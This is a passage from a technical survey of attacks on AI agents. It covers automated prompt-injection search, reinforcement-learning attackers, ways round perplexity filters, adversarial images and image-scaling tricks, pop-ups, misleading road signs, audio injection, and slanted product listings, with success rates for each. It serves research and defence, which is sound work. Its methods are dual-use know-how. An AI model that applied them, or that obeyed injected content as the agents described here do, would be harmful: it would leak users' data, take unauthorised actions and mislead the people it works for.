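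The agent also writes out its reasoning between reading the string and acting, so *UDora* (2025) and *OTora* (2026) include that reasoning in the search. The software runs the agent, selects points in its reasoning where it could mention the tool the attacker wants it to call, and adjusts the string to make that mention more likely. The new string changes the reasoning, so the software repeats the process until the agent reliably calls the tool.

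Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal. They placed 15 optimised tokens before a plainly worded instruction and 15 after it, which worked better than putting all 30 on one side. Each search ran for 800 rounds of 256 candidates, or about 205,000 in total. The attacks succeeded in 23.0% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

The gradients may not have contributed much to that result. In two of the four environments, the researchers replaced the tokens shortlisted by gradient with random ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts, versus about 25% for the original. So access to the model's weights is probably less of an advantage than it seems, at least for this method and model size.

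### Rewriting attacks from feedback

Black-box searches change whole phrases instead of single tokens, and another language model usually does the rewriting. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a black-box search called tree of attacks with pruning (TAP). In TAP, an attacker model writes several injections, the software tries each one on the agent, and a judge model scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring injections become branches of a tree, and the attacker model writes new versions of each, using its score and the agent's reply. The software discards the weakest before the next round.

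With the settings in this study, TAP tried roughly 100 candidates per search. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, almost twice GCG's rate, and took 0.6 hours per search compared with GCG's 1.5. Against GPT-5 it succeeded in only 4.5% of attempts, often because the agent asked the user a question instead of acting. TAP could also write a single text wrapper for any attacker goal. This wrapper succeeded in a similar 4.7% of attempts, but across four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations, about twice as many as the tailored attacks.

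The quality of the attacker model mattered most for these general wrappers. Against Qwen3-4B, wrappers written by GPT-5 succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those written by GPT-5-mini. Safety training can also hinder the attacker model. Some models refused to write injections, and a few wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them.

A real attacker may have no access to the agent's replies. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker learns only whether each attack worked, for instance by checking whether the stolen data has arrived in their inbox. Its method borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The method starts with a collection of known attack templates. In each round, it picks a promising template and has a small language model shorten, expand or rephrase it, combine it with another, or write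 a similar one.

Choosing which template to alter involves a trade-off between those that have done well and those that have had few tries. AgentVigil uses a standard rule for this, which in its usual form ranks each template by

average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the total number of tries, n is the number for this template and its descendants, and c sets the weight given to exploration. After 20 tries in total and with c = 1, a template with two tries gets a bonus of 1.22, and one with ten gets 0.55. The score itself also rewards templates that succeed on tasks where all earlier ones failed, which gives the search some guidance beyond a plain yes or no.

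In AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of search with three new templates in each. They tried the five best templates on new tasks with an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini. At least one of the five worked on 65% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. The search accounts for only part of this improvement. On the tasks used during the search, the handwritten attacks reached 38% and the starting collection reached 63%, and ten rounds of search raised the rate to 71%.

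*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewriting model more information. After each attempt, a set of rules labels the result as a success, a partial success, detected or ignored, and adds a short explanation. The rewriting model receives this along with the history of earlier attempts, so it can respond to the particular failure. For example, it can choose a better disguise if the agent recognised the attack, or fix the missing step if the agent did only part of what the attacker wanted. When several templates have failed, the software combines the lessons from them into a new one.

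An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B measured how much each of these parts contributed. The goals were harmful actions from another benchmark, and each rate is the share of goals achieved by the end of the search.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.0% |
| Rewriting only | 18.3% |
| Templates only | 24.2% |
| Templates and rewriting | 66.7% |
| Templates, rewriting and full history | 69.2% |

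The full version needed 2.7 rewrites per goal on average on this benchmark. For goals that involved finding private data and then sending it out, adding the history raised the rate from 34.4% to 60.2%, perhaps because the rewriting model could build on steps that had already worked.

IterInject's advantage over AgentVigil was smaller in AgentDojo. It did better on three of four models, with its best result on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.8% against 39.2%), and slightly worse on GLM-5.1. Chen and colleagues also achieved five of nine attacker goals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where an undisguised instruction achieved one. But they ran Claude Code with another company's model, MiniMax-M2.1, and automatically approved all permission requests, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Code as people normally use it.

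Other searches use the agent's behavior as feedback. *VeriGrey* (2026) records the sequence of tools the agent calls, so an attack that changes this sequence can count as progress even if it fails. *MUZZLE* (2026) monitors a web agent as it works, ranks as targets the parts of the page where an outsider could insert text, and then writes and refines an injection for them. It found 44 different attacks on copies of four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another.

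### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

These searches can reuse saved templates but otherwise start over for each new target. An alternative is to train a model to write effective attacks. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a group of injections for the same task, and each gets a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful injections more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how many standard deviations the reward is from the group's average. If one injection in eight works, its reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the reward for each failure is about 0.4 below.

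RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a separate attacker for each target and needs far more attempts than TAP or AgentVigil. When *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to test a defence, the attacker wrote eight injections for each of 310 training cases and went through the cases 20 times, about 50,000 injections in total. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports RL-Hammer success rates of 98% against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

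The method breaks down if the attacker never succeeds, because a group of identical rewards contains nothing to learn from. If each injection has a probability s of working, a group of K injections is useful with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 34% when s is 5%, but only 0.08% when s is 0.01%. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Attackers trained directly against them with RL-Hammer or a newer method, PISmith, never succeeded.

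Yin and colleagues trained one attacker, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, each harder to attack than the last. After training, on a benchmark of 560 cases, it succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. With ten attempts per case, the rates rose to 93.8% and 45.0%. Luna had been the model most resistant to Lee and colleagues' fragments.

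The order of the targets mattered. In a two-stage version of the training, starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the ten-attempt success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. The attacker had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini with tricks that almost never worked on Luna, so it had almost no successes to learn from in the second stage. Each target has to be weak enough for the current attacker to beat it occasionally.

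A developer attacking its own agent has better access than any outsider. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser. Before submitting an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would have produced, then revise it and try again several times. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so it hopes to find attacks before they do.

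In OpenAI's example, the attacker model placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that some attacks directed the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The company used the attacks to train a new version of the agent, but published no success rates, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

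Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) described OpenAI's later work more fully in *GPT-Red*. They trained the attacker together with a varied group of defending models, so that both sides kept improving. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a few tricks. The attacker could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, but it could test its attacks repeatedly and sometimes received a full record of what the defender did, often with the token probabilities. During training, it discovered the forged-reasoning attack that Ye and colleagues found independently. In scenarios from a public hacking competition, it found more working attacks than the human participants had.

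OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks. When Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against the finished model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker had a higher success rate against both of its GPT-5.6 targets. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training against one strong attacker can leave a model vulnerable to others.

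### Access, effort and results

The table compares the main methods. The results come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method | Feedback the attacker needs | Search effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Model weights and gradients | About 205,000 candidates per search | 23.0% per attempt (Qwen3-4B) |
| TAP | Agent's replies and tool calls | On the order of 100 candidates per search | 44.6% per attempt (Qwen3-4B), 4.5% (GPT-5) |
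| AgentVigil | Success or failure | 30 new templates, each tried on a sample of tasks | 65% of new tasks with five templates (o3-mini) |
| IterInject | Agent's visible replies and actions | 2.7 rewrites per goal on average | 69.2% of harmful-action goals after the search (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Staged reinforcement learning | Success or failure | Three rounds of training | 69.6% per attempt (GPT-5.6-Luna), 18.3% (GPT-5.6-Terra) |

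More training doesn't guarantee that one attack will outperform another. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, trained PISmith on its full published schedule, or about 45,000 injections. Both PISmith and RL-Hammer improved with longer training, but AutoDojo's own attack remained the strongest against eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AgentVigil averaged 30.0%, about half the rate of their fragment search.

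All these methods assume that the attacker can test attacks in advance. A seller could install the same shopping agent and try out listings on a private copy of the shop. The seller would find it harder to measure whether the agent also finished the user's real task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) includes this second goal in its reward so that the victim has less reason to be suspicious. According to the paper, this signal is realistically available mainly when the attacker controls the test environment or a developer is testing its own model.

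### Can a filter catch the strings?

Strings from GCG look like gibberish, which suggests filtering text by perplexity as an easy defence. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability a language model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high, so the filter can reject any text above a threshold. It can also check a short window at a time, because a few strange words may barely raise the average over a long, normal email.

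Perplexity filters work well against GCG. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a test of jailbreaks on chat models, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%. However, the same filter barely affected suffixes built from more natural text, whose success rate fell from 76.9% to 76.0%. The paper notes that scoring only the suffix, instead of the whole prompt, might catch more of them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) found that attacks succeeded less often when they had to stay below a perplexity limit, which forces attackers to use more fluent text.

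Even clumsy text can get past a perplexity filter. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that malicious documents had higher perplexity than ordinary ones, but repeating the malicious passage within a document brought its perplexity down to the normal range, because language models easily predict repeated text. Thresholds are also hard to set for an agent that reads account numbers, links and code as well as prose. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google notes that one threshold may not suit every topic, and expects such filters to work only on text that people can't interpret.

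Most of the stronger attacks on agents are readable. TAP, AgentVigil, IterInject and the attackers trained by reinforcement learning all use language models to write their injections. *Heads of Security* (2026) shows examples from two attackers trained with RL-Hammer against different defences. One wrote long messages that repeated the request, and the other wrote short messages claiming that the agent already had permission. Only the first attacker's examples worked, but neither attacker's looked like random tokens.

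A filter could instead look for commanding language, since many of the injections that worked on Qwen3-4B claimed special authority or announced an override. Hofer and colleagues found that these mostly failed against GPT-5. The ones that succeeded fitted the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injection was written as the bill's own payment instructions. A filter that blocked such text would also block real bills. GPT-5's response flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but its plan still included the attacker's details.

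## Altered images, screens and sounds

Filters that look for gibberish or commands check only an agent's text input. Agents also take in screenshots, photographs, camera images and sound recordings, and an attacker can alter any of these. Attackers manipulate images in three main ways. They can put readable text in a picture, which the model may treat as an instruction. They can change many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, so that the model misidentifies an item such as a shirt. Or they can add a deceptive interface element, such as a pop-up with a button, for the agent to click.

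An attacker can put text on a picture before posting it, and may be able to display a pop-up by buying an advert. Invisible pixel changes are harder, because the attacker has to calculate them using the agent's own model or a similar one whose weights are public.

### Small changes to many pixels

Models that accept images usually have an image encoder, which converts a picture into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the text. An attack can target the output of the whole model:

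choose δ to minimise −log p(y* | text, x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original picture, δ is the perturbation (the change added to it), and y* is again the attacker's target output, such as a tool call. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and δᵢ is the change to one of them. If the limit ε is 16, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

An attack on the encoder alone uses a target vector instead of a target output. For example, the attacker can alter a photograph of a cheap shirt until the encoder gives it almost the same vector as a photograph of an expensive one, so that the language model treats the cheap shirt as the expensive one.

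The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It calculates how each colour value affects the loss, moves every value slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. It repeats these steps, often thousands of times.

This is much easier than searching for words, where the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of each swap. Pixel values can change in very small steps, which makes the gradient more reliable, and they can all change at once. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values. If changing each value by one unit shifted a score inside the model by only 0.00001, changing them all by 16 units, each in the right direction, would shift the score by about 126.

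The perturbation also has to work after the agent's software has processed the image. A screenshot surrounds the attacker's picture with other text and images, and the software often shrinks the whole screen before the model receives it. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If the attack raises one pixel value by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16, their average doesn't change. Compression discards fine detail, which can weaken the perturbation further. Attackers can account for these steps by approximating them when they search for a perturbation.

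### Tracing an attack through an agent

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested perturbed images on web agents. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. Each task combines a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to add a particular product to the cart or report the wrong price. The attacker could change one piece of text or one image. The image took up less than 5% of the screenshot, and each of its colour values could change by at most 16.

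Each run started on the page with the attacker's content, and the researchers chose tasks that their best agent could complete without an attack. The success rates therefore apply to capable agents that have already found the malicious listing.

Some of the agents used a small open model to caption the images on a page. The researchers had this captioner's weights, so they could perturb a product photograph until the captioner produced text of their choice. The main model then received that text as an ordinary caption. The attack succeeded in 67% of attempts on an agent using GPT-4V and in 31% of attempts on one using GPT-4o.

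Without a captioner to attack, the researchers had to craft images against other models and rely on the attack transferring to GPT-4o. They used four versions of CLIP, an open model that gives similar vectors to a picture and a matching description. They altered each image to move its vector towards that of a false description and away from that of the true one. The attack succeeded in 19% of attempts when GPT-4o wrote its own captions, and in 10% when it received only the screenshot.

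The attack was difficult partly because the picture was small. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack worked 55% of the time when the picture was large relative to the screenshot and no other text described it, but 13% of the time when the picture was small and there was such text. Searching at a low resolution of 180 pixels also helped, probably because a higher resolution lets the search rely more on quirks of CLIP that other models don't share. The resolution at which GPT-4V received the picture made little difference.

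Wu and colleagues developed the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework to find out where attacks gain or lose strength. It represents the agent as a graph, with a connection wherever one component passes information to another. Each connection's weight is the share of runs in which the information passing along it would achieve the attacker's goal if everything downstream followed it perfectly. If 80% of captions are malicious and the main model acts on half of the malicious ones, the weight is 0.8 before the main model and 0.4 after it.

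In the captioner attack on GPT-4o, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so the main model blocked about two-thirds of the malicious captions. In the CLIP attack, only 38% of GPT-4o's own captions were malicious, but half of those led to the attacker's goal. The model may have blocked a smaller share in the CLIP attack because that attack mostly planted plain false descriptions, while many of the captioner's texts contained conspicuous orders.

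The framework also shows how adding a component to check the agent's work affects the attack success rate. One agent had an evaluator that reviewed each attempt and could make the agent try again. A second had a value function that scored several possible actions before the agent took one. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt. For the same agent without either component, the rate was 31%.

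| Component that received the malicious caption | Agent with an evaluator | Agent with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model that proposes actions | 25% | 26% |
| Only the added component | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 36% | 38% |

A check helped when it received clean information but hurt when it received the same tampered captions as the model it was checking. The differences are small, since five percentage points is only ten of the 200 tasks. Still, an attacker who controls a listing will usually reach both the model and its check, unless the builder keeps the listing away from one of them.

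### Patches that produce whole commands

An attacker can also use pixels to specify exactly what the agent does. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) created "malicious image patches" for agents that operate a Windows computer from screenshots. The patches were designed to make the agent output a complete program, 33 or 52 tokens long, which its software would run immediately. One program filled the computer's memory with junk and the other opened a website.

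The researchers placed the patch in a desktop background or a social media post, where it covered about a seventh of the screen. The agent's software ran a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements, and then resized the resulting image. Gradients can't pass through the parser, so the researchers optimized the patch on a screenshot with the boxes already drawn. They kept the patch clear of the boxes and checked regularly that the parser hadn't added any inside it. They replaced the resizing step with a smooth approximation.

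A patch optimised for one request and one screen worked every time on that pair but never on a different screen. Patches optimised over every combination of 12 requests and 12 screens took 20,000 to 28,000 steps to produce. They worked every time on new requests and screens when the model always chose its most likely token, and in 75–90% of attempts when it sampled more randomly. With a different screen parser and no random sampling, their success rate ranged from 40% to 98%. They also worked, though less reliably, when the agent encountered them partway through a task.

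These attacks require the model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch for three models in the open Llama 3.2 family, and it succeeded in more than nine out of ten attempts on each. It failed on a fourth model, the version of one of those three without instruction training. There is no evidence in the study that such a patch would work on a closed model, but many people build agents on open ones. An agent that shares a malicious post could also expose other agents to the patch, although the researchers didn't test this.

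### Wrong descriptions from closed models

False descriptions transfer between models much better than exact commands. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current approach. The attacker searches for a perturbation that makes a picture resemble a target picture to several open encoders at once, both overall and in its local details. The brightness and colour balance are varied during the search so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. The attacker then sends the result to a closed model, hoping that its encoder has learned similar features.

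Altered images still fool some recent closed models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described a perturbed picture of a pizza as elephants, even when used through their ordinary browser interfaces. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses a single perturbation to steer models' readings of many different pictures towards the same target, so attackers don't always need a new search for each picture.

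Success rates depend on how closely the model's description has to match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, its attack succeeded on 3.8% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 4.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. Versions of these models that reason before answering resisted the attack no better overall, with rates of 3.3%, 4.6% and 15.0%.

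In these tests, a model describes one picture, and no agent acts on the description. A seller could use the method to make a poor shirt look like a better one to an agent that relies on the photograph. But an agent also reads the title, price and reviews, and such text weakened the CLIP attack in Wu and colleagues' simplified test.

### Pop-ups

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) attack agents with visible pop-ups. They argue that an attack doesn't need to be invisible if nobody is watching the agent's screen. Their pop-ups had a headline to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click at certain coordinates, and an "OK" label that made the pop-up look like a button. When the agent also received a text list of the elements on the screen, the list included a misleading description of the pop-up.

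The researchers tested five models on 50 easy desktop software tasks from OSWorld and 72 tasks from VisualWebArena. The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. This is a rate per step, so it isn't comparable with the rates per task in other studies. The clicks had no effect in the test, but the agents still completed far fewer tasks, often because they ran out of steps.

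By default, the pop-up's headline summarised the user's request, which a real advertiser would rarely know. The researchers tested two alternatives, using GPT-4 Turbo for OSWorld and GPT-4o for VisualWebArena.

| Headline | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, screenshot and element list | VisualWebArena, screenshot and element list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
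| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Request guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

When the attacker had no inside knowledge, the attack was much weaker on websites but still strong on the desktop. Zhang and colleagues consider the pop-up's position less important than the user's request. For agents that used only screenshots, however, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3% when the pop-up's instructions used "here" instead of coordinates. An attacker would therefore need to know roughly where the pop-up will appear. The attack doesn't require model weights. All five models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

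### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Image-scaling attacks exploit the difference between the picture a person uploads and the smaller copy a model receives. If a system shrinks pictures to a quarter of their width and height, each block of 4 by 4 pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15.

The attacker has a light grey picture in which every pixel has a brightness of 200. They want a black letter T, five pixels wide and five high, to appear in the small copy. The letter needs nine black pixels, five for the bar and four for the stem. In each of the nine corresponding blocks, the attacker blackens only the pixel that the system will keep.

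| | Block inside the letter | Block outside the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size picture | 15 pixels at 200, one at 0 | 16 pixels at 200 |
| Small copy, keeping one pixel | 0 | 200 |
| Small copy, averaging all 16 | 187.5 | 200 |

At full size, the area contains nine isolated black dots among 400 pixels. In the small copy, the dots form a solid black T. If the system averages each block instead, the T is only slightly darker than the background.

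A real attack uses a photograph and makes the changes less noticeable. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes the task as finding a change Δ to a source picture S so that S + Δ still looks like S but becomes a chosen target picture when shrunk. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which blends nearby pixels before shrinking a picture, completely stopped the classic version of the attack in its tests and reduced performance by about 2%.

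Even so, the problem reappeared in commercial products. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated attacks on the AI agent Genspark and several Google products, including Google Assistant and the command-line agent Gemini CLI. Some of these systems used bicubic scaling, which calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones, some of which affect the result much more than others. The researchers changed the most influential pixels in dark parts of a picture, so the small copy showed black text on a red background. They first had to work out each system's scaling method by sending it test patterns, but they didn't need any model weights.

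In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the agent emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The agent's tool connection approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact picture the model receives.

Attackers can also refine these pictures using a model's responses. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that this raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 32.1% to 84.5%.

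*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to work words into textures such as leaves or reptile scales. The words are broad patterns of light and dark, so the averaging that happens when a picture is shrunk doesn't remove them. The researchers tested 300 pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus. They counted a success when a model reported the words in a small copy but not in the 512-pixel original. The average success rate was 58.75% for copies 64 pixels wide, 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336 pixels, so the attack mostly depends on extreme shrinking.

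In a web-agent test, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instructions in 67.67% of runs but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% under a baseline attack. In a separate test on a small open model, blurring and JPEG compression had almost no effect on the attack. A detector that compared the original image with nine smaller copies cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

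### Signs that misdirect robots and vehicles

Tiny perturbations are hard to use outdoors because distance, lighting and camera noise can destroy them, while readable text is more durable. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead drones and vehicles controlled by a model that processes images and text. Their software built a list of possible phrases and searched for the best combination of wording and colours. It needed only the model's responses, but the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the system's instructions.

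Signs inserted into images misled drones and a driving system controlled by GPT-4o. A drone chose a crowded rooftop for an emergency landing in 72.75% of attempts, the driving system chose the attacker's action in 81.8%, and a tracking drone accepted the wrong car in 92%. The signs worked about as well on new images of similar scenes.

The researchers also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to go ahead in 4.28% of attempts. A sign on the obstacle raised this to 87.76%, and a sign beside the route raised it to 92.50%. For InternVL, an open model, the rates with signs in those positions were 54.29% and 42.14%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

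Wording usually mattered more than appearance. In the landing test, optimising only the colours gave a success rate of 6.3%, optimising only the wording 25.5%, and optimising both 72.75%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Burbano and colleagues did not test a commercial self-driving car, which would normally have other safety systems.

Attackers can also disrupt a robot by keeping it stopped. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, cites attacks that do this with false but plausible warnings, and others that use speech or invented sensor readings.

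### Instructions hidden in sound

A sound recording is also a series of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a third party who can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The recording might be a video soundtrack, a voice message or one person's contribution to an online meeting. Their method, AudioHijack, makes the changes resemble the natural echo of a room, which is less noticeable than added noise.

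The researchers optimised 15-second recordings over 100 user requests and tested them on 100 others. Across 13 open models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% per attempt, depending on the behaviour the attacker wanted. In the most elaborate attack, the model looked up the user's calendar and emailed the entries to the attacker. SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15–42%. It converts sound into only 1,000 possible tokens, so there were far fewer options to search than with models that process continuous audio.

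The attacker could also alter just a small part of a longer recording. In one test, the attacker only tried to make the smallest model ignore the audio. Altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then played recordings made on local models to commercial voice agents. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Recordings made for Voxtral Mini also worked 41% of the time on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The researchers used only recordings that had already succeeded locally, so the rates measure transfer rather than overall success. In each case they also had the weights of the same model or a close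 relative. An attacker wouldn't have these weights if the voice agent's developer kept the whole model family private.

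## False or slanted content that gives no orders

Suppose the T-shirt seller deletes every instruction from the listing, visible or hidden. The title now starts with "Best Seller", forty fake reviews praise the fit, and a crossed-out higher price suggests a discount, much as in the scenario Mo and colleagues imagined. The agent may still choose this shirt over a better one, because its job is to compare shirts and it relies on the listings for evidence.

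A detector that looks for commands will miss this content because it contains none. Honest listings for popular shirts also contain the words "Best Seller", and only the shop's sales records distinguish them from the false one. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would correctly treat the claims as data and still rely on them.

Sellers can slant a listing in several ways, and researchers measure the effects differently.

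| What the seller changes | Example on the T-shirt listing | Measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the agent can't check | Invented reviews or awards | Change in purchases compared with an honest listing |
| Presentation of true facts | Clearer title, better place on the page | Change in the probability of selection when only one attribute changes |
| Text optimised for rank | String of tokens that means nothing to shoppers | Change in the item's rank over repeated runs |

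### False claims

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market to test false claims. Customer agents looked for a restaurant or building contractor that met a list of requirements, messaged the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. The researchers gave some businesses fake awards, certificates or reviews, or warnings that rivals might cause food poisoning. They compared these with honest descriptions and with prompt injections, and counted the payments each manipulated business received, out of a maximum of three.

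GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false claims, and the manipulated businesses typically averaged less than one payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any tactic, including the injections. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to sway. Fake credentials and invented popularity worked particularly well on the two open models.

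The customers' requests may have helped the stronger models. Each request named particular dishes and amenities, so an agent could compare restaurants on points that an invented award didn't affect. None of the tactics involved lying about those points, such as by falsely claiming to have parking. An agent could not detect such a lie if it could only ask the restaurant.

*ScamWorld* (2026) tested six models on 363 scam websites. Of these, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. The most successful sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. Agents were better at noticing that a site seemed untrustworthy than at explaining how it would take the user's money. Some agents also suspected that they were being tested, so they may be less careful with real purchases. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about a test most often, in 70% of its runs.

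### True facts and a model's biases

A seller can also gain an advantage without lying. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured which features of a listing influence shopping agents. Their mock shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The agent had to choose one product for a typical person and was not told of any preferences.

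Because the researchers varied each feature at random, they could separate its effect from the quality of the product. They fitted a standard model of choice in which changing one feature turns a selection probability p into

p × eᵇ ÷ (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

where b is the estimated effect of the change. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge has a b of 1.06, which raises a 10% chance of selection to 24.3%. The table applies the formula to four changes, each starting from 10%.

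| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The figures for ratings and reviews also suggest how much fake reviews could help a seller, since the agent can't tell which reviews are real. Labels warning that only a few items remained didn't help sellers, and they made Gemini less likely to choose the labeled product.

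Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column instead. These biases persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data with no web page, and telling it to ignore position didn't remove them. Also telling it to prioritise price greatly reduced the effect of the badge. A user who asks for a cheap T-shirt is therefore somewhat better protected against the badge's influence than one who asks for a good T-shirt.

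In Microsoft's simulated market, the order in which offers arrived mattered even more. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the fake awards, took the first offer every time in some tests. A business could exploit this bias by replying faster than its competitors.

### One listing before and after a change

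Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could tailor a listing to these agents. They ran 200 shopping sessions and picked one product. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features and the sales shares of all eight products, and told it to rewrite the product's title without inventing any features. They then repeated the 200 sessions with the same page layouts, changing only the title.

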